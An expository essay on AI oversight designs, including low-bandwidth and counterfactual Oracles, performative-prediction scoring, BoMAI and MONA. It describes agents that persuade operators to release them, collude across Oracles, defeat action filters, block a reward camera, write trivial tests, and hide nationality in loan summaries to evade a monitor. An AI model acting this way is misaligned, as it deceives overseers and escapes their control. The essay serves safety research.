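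The Oracle's choice carries at most log₂|L| bits, or about 9 bits for 500 companies. The length of the entries doesn't matter. If L contains 1,000 research proposals of 50 pages each, the Oracle contributes only about 10 bits, because people wrote the pages. Armstrong suggests that the designer fund the project the Oracle picks and another chosen at random, and reward the Oracle if its pick does better. The judgement of "better" can be entirely subjective, as long as the Oracle can predict it. *Contest*, the announcement of a 2019 competition for good questions to ask an Oracle, describes the same scheme for a million projects, which is about 20 bits.

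A list of permitted outputs rules out much useful work. The Oracle can pick the best of a thousand proposals but can't write a better one, explain its choice or point out that the question makes no sense. *Contest* also notes that users can't clarify their terms in a long discussion.

### Estimating the shortest dangerous message

To decide how long L can be, Armstrong supposes that the Oracle knows an argument that would persuade its operator to release it. Longer arguments are more likely to persuade, so there should be a shortest dangerous message, of length K bits. The designer estimates K and keeps the number of entries in L far below 2^K.

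Armstrong makes this precise by replacing the argument with a secret key, which the Oracle tries to pass to an eavesdropper who sees every answer. Suppose the key has K random bits. Each answer leads the eavesdropper to one guess, so with |L| possible answers she can be right for at most |L| of the 2^K possible keys. If the key has 20 bits and there are 1,000 possible answers, her chance of learning the key is at most about 0.1%.

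However, the design is safe only if L contains no dangerous answer, whatever its length. A persuasive argument differs from a random key in that one dangerous message makes even a very short list unsafe, while a list of a million numbers may be perfectly safe if people only copy the chosen number into a table. Shortness is only evidence of safety, because a short list is easier to check and leaves less room for a message that nobody intended.

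The designer also has to check what people will do with each answer. A commenter on *Contest* imagines an Oracle that recommends one of several courses of action while a hostile AI is about to emerge. If one course would stop the hostile AI, which would otherwise give the Oracle its maximum reward, the Oracle will recommend a different one. This could happen even if the list had only two courses and both looked like sensible policies.

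Armstrong treats K as unknown. It could be very small if the software that confines the Oracle is easy to hack, or huge if the Oracle has to convince a large group of sceptics who each hold a veto. A successful attack of m bits proves that K is at most m, but a failed attack proves little about how large K must be, since a more capable system might find a message that the testers missed. Armstrong mentions informal games in which one person plays the Oracle and often persuades another to release it, but these give only an upper limit for K. When the recipient is another AI system, that limit can be very low. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a single colon, which takes 8 bits, led some judge models to mark an empty answer as correct.

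K also depends on what the recipient already has. The name of a program is short even if the program is long and destructive, so an operator who connects the Oracle's answers to a new tool may lower K without changing L. An estimate of K from one installation may therefore not hold for another.

### Answers that make themselves true

An Oracle limited to a safe list of answers can still influence its reward. If investors trust the Oracle, naming a company may push up its share price and improve its rank. This is gaming rather than tampering, because the answer changes the market but the ranking still measures the market correctly.

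Armstrong recommends asking questions that are *top answer preserving*. Let φ stand for the case in which the Oracle gives no answer, and let E[R(o) | φ] be the expected reward that answer o would deserve in that case. A question is top answer preserving if, with both maxima taken over L,

argmax E[R(o) | φ] = argmax E[R(o) | o].

The answer that scores highest when people hear no answer also scores highest when they hear one. Announcing an answer may change the scores, as long as the same answer still scores highest.

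Armstrong also simulated a market that can break this condition. It has 26 companies, A to Z, whose average profits fall in steps of 1 from 23 for A to −2 for Z. Actual profits vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. When the Oracle names a company, that company's profit rises by 10 if it is A, C, E or any other second letter after that, and falls by 10 otherwise.

Armstrong's Oracle chose among 14 companies at a time, but two are enough to show the problem. Company B averages 22 and Company I averages 15, so B will almost certainly win if the Oracle names neither. Naming Company B cuts its average to 12, so Company I wins. Naming Company I raises its average to 25, so it wins then too. An Oracle rewarded for accuracy will therefore name Company I, which makes the weaker company win even though both answers are harmless to read. The Oracle will be right about 98% of the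 time.

### Forecasts of two outcomes and of three

An Oracle can also answer with probabilities. Designers can reward these with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives a forecaster its highest expected score for reporting what it believes. For example, the quadratic rule gives a forecast (p₁, …, pₙ) the score 2pᵢ − (p₁² + … + pₙ²) when outcome i occurs. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on these rules assumes the forecast cannot affect the event. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that when the forecast can affect the event, proper rules can reward manipulation, even for a single yes-or-no event.

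Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked how honest a scoring rule can make such a forecaster. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI announces a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run then becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

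A forecast is honest if f(p) = p, which holds at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the quadratic rule, forecasts of 10% and 90% each have an expected score of 0.82, and a forecast of 60% has 0.52. But the AI gets the highest available expected score, 0.892, by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the probability of a run 94.6%. The AI therefore exaggerates, and probably causes a run that a forecast of 10% would probably have prevented.

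Allowing only two answers, 10% and 90%, would stop the exaggeration. The AI would still decide whether the bank probably fails, and the quadratic rule gives it no reason to prefer either answer.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the right scoring rule can make the exaggeration in an optimal forecast as small as the designer likes, provided the question has two outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit. This limit is a Lipschitz constant λ, meaning that changing the forecast by some amount changes the true probabilities by at most λ times that amount. For any λ and any ε > 0, there is a scoring rule under which every optimal forecast is within ε of the true probabilities, for every function f from forecasts to true probabilities that respects the limit.

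The reason is fairly simple. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecast p, and let g be its slope. Setting the derivative of the expected score to zero shows that at the best forecast, unless it is 0 or 1,

p − f(p) = f′(p) · g(p)/g′(p).

If the designer chooses a rule with g(p) = e^(cp), then g(p)/g′(p) is 1/c, so the error is at most λ/c. A large c therefore keeps the error small.

A large c also makes the penalty for a given misstatement depend heavily on the true probability. In the bank example, λ is about 1.25, so guaranteeing an error of at most 5 percentage points requires a c of about 25. The penalty is then more than 400 million times as large when the true probability is 90% as when it is 10%. For a guarantee of 1 percentage point, the ratio is more than 10^43. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this problem, and that the ratio grows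 exponentially as ε shrinks. They warn that an AI trained with such a rule may predict much less accurately where the penalties are small.

Near-honesty also does not determine which honest forecast the AI will choose. The exponential rule gives a higher reward for higher values of p, so the AI would favour the 90% forecast among the three honest ones, which makes a bank run likely. The designer could reverse this by defining p as the probability that no run occurs, but would have to know in advance which outcome is better.

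Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the guarantee is impossible with three outcomes. For any positive λ, once ε is small enough, every proper scoring rule has some f within the limit for which no optimal forecast is within ε of the truth. A three-outcome forecast can change along a line where G stays level, whereas a two-outcome forecast can only raise or lower a single probability. In the proof, f makes the outcome easier to predict when the forecast is misstated along this line, which raises the forecaster's expected score by more than the misstatement lowers it.

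The proof establishes only a small unavoidable error, about 0.013λ when λ is small. Errors under an ordinary rule can be much larger. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated the quadratic rule in 948 randomly generated environments with five outcomes, and the best forecast was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. The environments were artificial and f was always linear, so this average is weak evidence of the size of errors in a real market.

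The contrast between two outcomes and three concerns how many outcomes the question has, not how many forecasts the Oracle may choose from. In the two-outcome theorem, the forecaster may announce any probability from 0 to 1, so it has infinitely many possible outputs. A question about which of 500 companies will do best has 500 outcomes, even if the Oracle may choose from only a few forecasts.

### Silence and timing

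Counting the entries in L can underestimate how much information the Oracle conveys. If a yes-or-no Oracle may also decline to answer, it has three outputs. If it can choose which second of an hour to answer in, it has 3,600 options, or almost 12 bits, more than it gets from choosing among 1,000 companies. Software can remove the choice of timing by releasing every answer after a fixed delay. The option to decline is harder to remove, because an honest system sometimes has no good answer.

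In *How to safely use an optimizer*, Fischer (2024) proposes a way to get long outputs, such as programs or machine designs, from a powerful Oracle that may be pursuing something else. The designer accepts only a random selection of the possible outputs. A hash function assigns each output one of m values, and only outputs with one particular value are accepted. The Oracle could defeat this restriction by giving no output.

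Suppose 10^18 outputs would satisfy the request, and a million of them are dangerous. If m is 10^12, the chance that the filter lets any dangerous output through is at most one in a million, while about a million satisfactory outputs remain. These can be as long as the task requires. The method relies on dangerous outputs being rare among the satisfactory ones, but it doesn't need a short list or an estimate of K.

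The filter needs a good choice of m, and the designer won't know the numbers in this example. If the Oracle returns nothing, the designer may decide the filter is too strict and reduce m, so a deceptive Oracle could withhold its answers until this happens. Once m falls to 100,000, the filter lets through about ten dangerous outputs on average. Fischer suggests comparing the answers of several different Oracles, but concedes that they might all withhold answers to the same kinds of question.

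A commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer* argues that even one bit could be too much. In the commenter's example, a plan to cure cancer needs a database, and two respectable products are available. One has a history of shipping with default passwords. An Oracle that would benefit from a leak could choose that one every time, and reviewers would see nothing suspicious in the plan.

Another commenter replies that Fischer's filter doesn't allow this choice. If two plans pass the filter, the Oracle can choose between them, but both were selected by chance, and it can't change one detail and keep the rest. The reply seems right. If half of all satisfactory plans use the insecure database, a choice between two random plans lets the Oracle raise the probability of using that database from 50% to 75%. If only one plan in a million is dangerous, the choice raises the probability of a dangerous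 plan to about two in a million. A list that people write lacks this protection, because its entries may differ in exactly the detail that matters. An operator who asks the Oracle which of the two databases to use gives it the one-bit choice that the first commenter described.

### Showing human evaluators only short messages

People who grade AI systems are part of the reward process, so an output that manipulates them is a form of reward tampering. One proposal for protecting them comes from work on iterated distillation and amplification, a training method devised by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In this method, a person answers difficult questions with help from AI assistants that handle parts of the questions. A new system learns to imitate the combined result, then serves as the assistant in the next round.

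In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders gives his own reading of Christiano's approach and distinguishes high-bandwidth from low-bandwidth oversight. In low-bandwidth oversight, a person sees only one short message at a time, in the hope that a message that short cannot contain an attack. The proposal thus depends on K in the same way as the low-bandwidth Oracle.

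If the limit is strict enough, people could check every possible message beforehand. There are about a million possible 20-bit messages. Reviewing them at one minute each would take one person about 17,500 hours, or almost nine years of full-time work, which a team could manage. With 40 bits, which is only five characters of ordinary text, the work would take a million times as long. If the limit allows whole sentences, people therefore have to rely on an estimate of K instead of a complete check.

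Short messages also deprive evaluators of context. Suppose an evaluator sees a 1,000-word essay in pieces of 20 words. She can check a date or a sum, but she can't see whether the conclusion contradicts the introduction. Checking every pair would take 1,225 comparisons, and some contradictions only appear across three or more pieces. An assistant could summarise the essay for her, but she would then have to trust the summary. She would also find it hard to apply some of her knowledge to fragments, such as her sense of whether a translation keeps the tone of the original.

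This loss makes ordinary gaming harder to catch. An essay can be misleading as a whole even if each sentence is accurate, so a limit that protects the evaluator from manipulation may make her grades a worse measure of quality.

### How learning algorithms respond to blocked actions

A permitted list removes options before the system chooses, but supervisors of robots and software agents often replace an unsafe action after the agent has selected it. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies what agents learn from these replacements. In its model, a policy π proposes actions, and P_A(a | π, s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Because P_A can depend on the whole policy, the model covers supervisors who inspect an agent before letting it act.

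Langlois and Everitt compared four learning algorithms. Three of them estimate an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next action, and they differ in which next action they use. Q-learning uses the best available action, even if the supervisor would block it. Virtual Sarsa uses the action that the agent's policy would propose. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was actually taken, including any override. The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, tries out whole policies and favours those that collect more reward, without estimating the value of individual actions.

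In the main test, an agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. It can then complete the task or exploit a flaw in the reward. In the simulation, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In reality, completing the task earns 2 and exploiting the flaw earns 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy does in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, and the agent gets −3.

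The table gives the policies that the algorithms learned in all 100 training runs, with the average reward that follows from the rules.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, blocked | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, blocked | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, blocked | 0.6 |
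| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task would average a reward of 1.8. The evolution strategy beat this by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the reward flaw in reality. Empirical Sarsa avoided the supervisor by choosing the simulation. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept attempting the exploit and getting caught. Langlois and Everitt consider the last two arguably the most preferable, despite their low reward, because their behaviour makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

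Ignoring overrides is not always desirable. Langlois and Everitt also used two of Leike and colleagues' grids, one with an off switch that the agent can disable and one with a bottle of whisky that makes its later moves erratic. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. In both grids, something changes the agent's actions after it has chosen them, and each algorithm either accounts for such changes in both grids or ignores them in both.

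Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nobody intervened, provided it keeps trying every action in every state. The proof applies to agents that store a separate value for each combination of state and action, which large neural networks don't do. They also describe a 2018 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter. An agent that ignores the filter is also risky, because it never learns to avoid the blocked action and will carry it out as soon as the filter fails or somebody removes the filter.

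## How small outputs add up over steps and across systems

A designer who vets every entry in the permitted list L has checked each answer on its own, but people rarely ask an Oracle just one question. An Oracle that gives one 5-bit answer a day chooses from only 32 options each time, yet over a year it transmits 1,825 bits, enough for about 228 characters of ordinary text. The designer has not checked what messages those answers could encode together.

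### Two safe halves of an unsafe answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke use two Oracles to illustrate the problem. The designer is confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but has a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. If the designer asks one Oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5, each Oracle chooses from 32 vetted messages, but the combined answer is one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations that nobody has vetted. If one of these would persuade the operator to release both Oracles, each can supply half of it, and both collect the reward for escaping. They don't need to communicate if each can work out what the other will say.

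Armstrong and O'Rourke require the designer to verify and reward each answer before asking the next question. After the first Oracle answers, someone checks that its 5 bits are half of the correct answer, and the designer rewards it and shuts it down. The second Oracle starts only after that. All 1,024 combinations are still possible, but the first Oracle no longer gains by choosing its half to help form a dangerous combined answer.

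This procedure works best when someone can check the first half of the answer before asking for the second. Suppose an engineer is looking for one faulty component among 1,024, arranged in 32 panels of 32. The first Oracle names a panel, the engineer tests it, and the second Oracle names a component on that panel. But if the question is which of 1,024 companies will do best next year, nobody can check the first half of the answer until the year is over, by which time the answer is no longer useful.

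The check on the second half also needs care, because a person who has already read the first half will see the whole message before the second Oracle's reward is settled. Suppose exactly one of the 1,024 combinations is dangerous and the first Oracle answers honestly. If all first halves are equally likely, there is a 1 in 32 chance that the first Oracle's answer matches the first half of the dangerous message, and the second Oracle can then complete it. Having a program check the answer instead of a person would avoid this.

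The Oracles in this argument are perfect reasoners, and trained agents may find it harder to collude. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe an experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The winner of each auction earned the difference between its private limit and the price. Each agent had the higher limit in half the auctions, so both would have gained by taking turns to win for a penny. Agents rewarded for the whole series tried to coordinate, for instance by opening with a bid of 0.0001 to signal a high limit and 0.01 to signal a low one. But they never settled on this and ended up bidding up to their limits, as did agents that learned from one auction at a time. Farquhar and colleagues suspect problems with their training set-up, so this is only weak evidence that collusion is hard to learn.

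### Reward that ends with the question

A single Oracle that answers many questions raises the same problem if it maximises its total reward. It can accept a slightly lower reward for one answer if that answer helps it earn more on a later one. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require episodic reward, under which the Oracle maximises only the reward for its next output and has no reason to prepare for later ones.

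This works only if the reward arrives before the answer takes effect. An Oracle that predicts share prices a year ahead gets its reward a year later, and the effects of its answer during that year can raise the reward. Asking about nearer events helps with this problem, but asking fewer questions doesn't.

A system trained with episodic reward can still learn to favour long-term effects. The reward formula may ignore the future, but the system's behaviour comes from the whole process that produced it, including how developers decided which versions to keep.

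### Three actions and thirty recommendations

Recommender systems, which choose what a media platform's users see next, often have rewards that span many steps. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates one with just three actions: recommending a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing article. The system makes 30 recommendations to each user and earns a reward of 1 for every click. Any of the three actions would pass a safety check, but 30 recommendations allow 3^30, or about 206 trillion, different sequences.

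Each simulated user has three click probabilities, one for each kind of article. A "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance for each of the other two kinds. Showing a left-wing or right-wing user an article from the opposing side raises their chance of clicking articles from their own side, up to 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. The system can't observe the probabilities, only how many articles of each kind it has shown and how many the user clicked.

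Showing the strong left user right-wing articles can increase total clicks over 30 recommendations, even though each one gets 0.1 clicks on average instead of the 0.4 a left-wing article would get. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. If eight right-wing articles were enough to push the user to the 0.75 limit, those eight would get 0.8 clicks on average and the remaining 22 recommendations would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

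Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the system with Q-learning on five users, two on the left, two on the right and one in the centre. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence testing their preferences with centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which polarised them, and in the second half mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not change the centrist's preferences because the simulation gave it no way to. It went through the same three phases with users whose preferences it had not encountered in training.

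A much simpler policy, which recommends articles at random for the first ten steps and then recommends only the source with the best click rate, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept converging on the polarising strategy even though a safer one was nearly as good. But the comparison probably understates the reward from polarising users. About a third of random recommendations to a left-wing or right-wing user come from the opposing side, so the simple policy also polarises users a little and gains reward from doing so.

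Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that user tampering is not reward tampering, because the reward is a count of clicks and the system doesn't interfere with the counting. They call user tampering "transition tampering", because the system changes how its environment responds to its actions. In the formula R(O(s)), the system changes s and leaves R and O alone, which makes user tampering a form of reward gaming. But the clicks are also the system's only feedback, and Everitt and colleagues classify manipulating a person who gives feedback as tampering. The classification depends on whether the designer meant users to be part of the reward process or part of the world that the reward measures.

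The experiment shows that a standard algorithm can find a manipulative strategy when one exists, but not that real platforms polarise people this way, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation. They also used a basic form of Q-learning, without the neural networks that large platforms would need.

Rewarding the system only for the next click would have removed the strategy here, because every polarising recommendation reduces clicks in the short term. But if the simulation instead made people more extreme when they read articles from their own side, a system rewarded this way would still polarise them, though it wouldn't have learned to do so to gain later clicks.

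### Incentives that short-sighted training can still reveal

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this sort of influence more generally in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for an algorithm changing the distribution of its own inputs. A recommender causes such a shift when its choices change what users like or drive some of them away. Either effect can leave it with users who are easier to please.

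*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* distinguishes whether an incentive is present, revealed or pursued. An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and training would acquire the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. Episodic reward is meant to keep the incentive to influence users hidden. The incentive is still present, because influencing users would raise the system's long-run score.

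Good behaviour is poor evidence that an incentive is hidden from a learner, because the learner may have lacked the capacity, training or luck to find the behaviour the incentive rewards. The bidding agents, for example, had an incentive to collude over the whole series but stopped after briefly trying it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner can be expected to pursue any incentive its training reveals.

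According to Kasirzadeh and Evans, the learners were simple neural networks under population-based training, which trains many copies of a system at once and periodically replaces the weaker copies with versions of the stronger ones. This selection can bring back long-term incentives that the reward formula leaves out.

Suppose several copies of a recommender each serve their own group of users, and each learns only from the current week's clicks. Ordinary articles get 60 clicks a week. Provocative articles get 5 fewer clicks that week but make users click 15 more times the following week.

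| Copy | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ordinary | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 240 |
| Always provocative | 55 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 265 |

In any week, a copy would get 5 more clicks by choosing ordinary articles, so learning from weekly clicks favours ordinary articles. But if the developer compares the copies after four weeks and keeps the best, the copy that chose provocative articles wins. It would win even if the developer looked only at the fourth week, because by then its users have changed. A company that regularly keeps the best-performing version of its system would select for the same behaviour, perhaps without noticing. To know whether a reward is episodic, a designer has to examine how versions are compared as well as how each one learns.

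### The boxed myopic agent

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines episodic reward with a physical barrier, so that the agent receives its reward before its outputs affect the outside world. The theoretical agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, it displays a message of limited length on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.

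No information can leave the room while the door is closed. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door opens, and every remaining step earns a reward of 0. The operator can then leave, and the next episode begins only when an operator returns and starts it. BoMAI has therefore received all the reward it is trying to maximise before its messages can affect the outside world. Because ending the episode early sets the remaining rewards to 0, BoMAI has a reason to keep the operator in the room, but each episode has a time limit.

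Unlike the low-bandwidth Oracle, BoMAI can write whole arguments or research proposals. Its design controls when its outputs can affect the outside world, and doesn't depend on estimating how short a dangerous message could be.

BoMAI could misunderstand where its reward comes from, like the agent in Cohen's later thought experiment about the magic box and the camera. The computer stores each reward in memory, so BoMAI could take its reward to be either the number the operator types or the number in the memory cell. Under the second hypothesis, BoMAI could increase its reward by tricking the operator into starting a process in the outside world that later alters the cell.

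Cohen and colleagues try to steer BoMAI away from the second hypothesis by penalizing memory use. BoMAI chooses among models of the world, each a simple computer program that predicts observations and rewards. A program may use unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ cells during an episode, and its initial weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is ½, a model that needs 100 extra cells starts with about 10^30 times less weight. The intuition is that predicting events in the room takes less memory than predicting events in both the room and the outside world. BoMAI should therefore choose a model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens, which would give it no reason to try to influence that world.

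The proofs rest on two main assumptions.

1. The true model of the world is among those BoMAI considers, and the true policy of a human mentor is among the policies it considers. The mentor, who is a different person from the operator, chooses BoMAI's actions during some episodes so that it can learn from them.
2. Any sufficiently accurate model in which reward depends on what BoMAI causes outside during an episode needs more memory than the true model.

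From the first assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of handing an episode to the mentor falls towards zero. From both assumptions, they prove that the probability that BoMAI goes on using dangerous models forever approaches zero as β does. They call the other models *benign*. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer itself.

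The safety theorem applies only in the limit. It gives no number of episodes after which BoMAI is safe, and early on the agent might still use a dangerous model. Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent would quickly learn that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. That seems plausible, but they don't prove it.

Lowering β also weakens the guarantee that the mentor can soon step back if the true model needs a fair amount of memory. The harsher penalty on memory use gives such a model a smaller initial weight, and the upper bound on the mentor's involvement is inversely proportional to that weight.

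The second assumption has little empirical support so far. Cohen and colleagues examined a public leaderboard for reinforcement-learning agents and found that, among agents with above-median scores, those in larger environments used more memory. They offer this as a proof of concept, but it falls far short of comparing models of a room with models of the whole world. BoMAI itself could never run in practice, because it would have to simulate the world under an enormous number of hypotheses.

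A benign model can still allow tampering inside the room. BoMAI may gain by deceiving the operator with a convincing but wrong answer, or by threatening harm outside the room unless it receives a reward of 1. Cohen and colleagues argue that such a threat would be hard to make credible because BoMAI could act on it only through the operator, who can leave the room and do nothing. To counter deception, they suggest asking BoMAI in a later episode for the best argument against an earlier answer, when it no longer gains from defending it.

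### One-step training with an overseer's approval

Sealing a room is impractical for a system that browses the web or edits files, because its actions affect the outside world immediately. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which Farquhar and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, instead limits how far ahead training can reward an agent's actions. In state s, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a with the highest value of

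immediate reward(s, a) + expected later rewards.

MONA favours the action with the highest value of

immediate reward(s, a) + approval(s, a),

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, provided that each step looks useful to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under this rule the agent has an incentive to control its immediate state, reward and approval, but no incentive to control later states or rewards.

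MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which the high reward requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. This is the two-Oracle problem within a single agent. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both the same rewards at each step.

In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that should pass them. Another model checks the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent had a lower observed reward but did much better on a separate set of good tests. (The researchers had told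 the model to act like a bad programmer so that it would have something left to learn, which makes the test less realistic.)

In the second environment, the model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then uses only the summary to accept or reject the loan. The data are rigged so that nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. Correct decisions score +1 and wrong ones −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 with almost no penalties by conveying the information through the summary's tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and raised doubts about an English applicant with identical figures. Signalling "accept" or "reject" takes only one bit, which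 is easy to hide in a summary of several sentences. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

The third environment involves reward tampering. An agent on a small grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designer wants only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box there. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. The step penalties total at most 0.5 over a full 50-step episode, so pushing in both boxes always earns more than pushing in one. An agent that plans over the whole episode learns to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushes in one box and stops.

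Farquhar and colleagues also tested horizons between these extremes. As the agent optimised over more steps, it blocked the camera from more starting positions. They then made tampering harder by using four semi-transparent boxes. They varied whether the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer its horizon could be before it learned to tamper. Enlarging the grid made little difference to this pattern, because it lengthened both the honest solution and the tampering one.

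A designer who wants a longer horizon therefore has to estimate how many steps the shortest hack takes, much as the designer of a low-bandwidth Oracle has to estimate K, the length of the shortest dangerous message. Adding actions can make the estimate too high. If the agent could block the camera from a distance, it would need fewer steps to tamper, and a previously safe horizon might become unsafe.

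Even a one-step horizon does not fully prevent reward hacking. An agent may take the first step of a hack because that step happens to earn a good reward, then learn the rest. A model may also pursue hacks for reasons unrelated to this stage of training. MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing a program that recognises each test and returns the expected result. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge, so part of the problem still depends on the size of individual outputs.

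How much performance the MONA agent loses depends on the overseer's approval. If approval perfectly predicts the value of acting optimally from then on, the agent is optimal. If approval accurately predicts how well an expert would do from then on, the agent earns at least as much observed reward as the expert. On the grid, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task without approval. It also needed a longer horizon to do well when approval was noisy, although some horizons still gave good results without tampering.

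MONA would probably miss excellent strategies that nobody can recognise as excellent. The standard example is move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Top players at first took it for a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Partly for this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but proposed it for future ones whose hacks people might be unable to detect.

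The overseer also has to judge an action without observing its results. In one version of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. Although its training was still short-sighted, the agent learned to slant its summaries so that the copy made the rewarded decision, and nationality affected the outcome again.

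## Separating the reward from the effects of the output

A strict limit on outputs could stop an agent from slanting a summary to win approval, but it would also rule out much useful work. Designers can instead leave the output space large and arrange the feedback so that no output can raise its own reward by changing the world. Everitt and colleagues prefer this approach because they don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to keep working as agents become more capable.

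### The counterfactual Oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the counterfactual Oracle to answer questions about a measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months. Each time it gives an answer o, a random draw decides whether people will read it. Usually they do, but only after the Oracle has received a reward of 0 and shut down. Occasionally the draw produces an *erasure event*, E, and nobody ever sees the answer. A program stores it, waits for the true value of F, and scores the answer. The reward is

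reward = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which for a numerical question means that the average score is highest when o equals the average of F. One example is S = −(F − o)².

Answers that people read contribute nothing to the reward, so the Oracle's choice matters only when E happens. Let μ be the average of F given E. With the squared-error rule,

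average score given E = −Var(F | E) − (μ − o)².

The Oracle can't change the variance or μ, because nobody reads o. The second term is highest when o = μ, so the best answer is the expected value of F in a world where nobody sees the prediction.

Suppose a city asks a counterfactual Oracle how many cars will cross a bridge on Friday. If nobody publishes a forecast, 10,000 will cross. If the city publishes a forecast of 10,000, some drivers will stay away and only 8,000 will cross. The Oracle still answers 10,000, because it predicts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast.

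The counterfactual Oracle gains nothing from producing e, the output that would lead to its release. If people read e, the episode has already ended with a reward of 0. If they don't, nobody releases the Oracle, and e scores badly as an answer. This holds however many possible outputs the Oracle has, so it can answer a long list of questions at once, with the scores added together.

The Oracle can also choose which outcome to report on. Suppose it names an outcome and gives it a probability o. In an erasure, it scores 2o − o² if the outcome occurs and −o² if it doesn't. If the outcome's real probability is p, the Oracle gets its highest average score, p², by reporting o = p. Naming an outcome with a probability of 50% scores 0.25 on average and naming one with 30% scores 0.09, so the Oracle names the most likely outcome and reports its real probability.

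The Oracle must not be able to predict the draw. If it could predict that people were about to read an answer, every possible answer would get the same reward of 0, so the reward would give it no incentive to be accurate.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, profits ranged from 25 for the first company down to 0 for the last. If people did read it, the company made 70% of that baseline plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company with a baseline of 6 and a prediction of 6 therefore made 7.8. The network learned only from predictions that were erased unread. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on the predictions people read did not. Under these rules, a perfect baseline prediction falls short of the actual profit by 30% of the baseline, which gives an average squared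 error of about 19 if every company comes up equally often.

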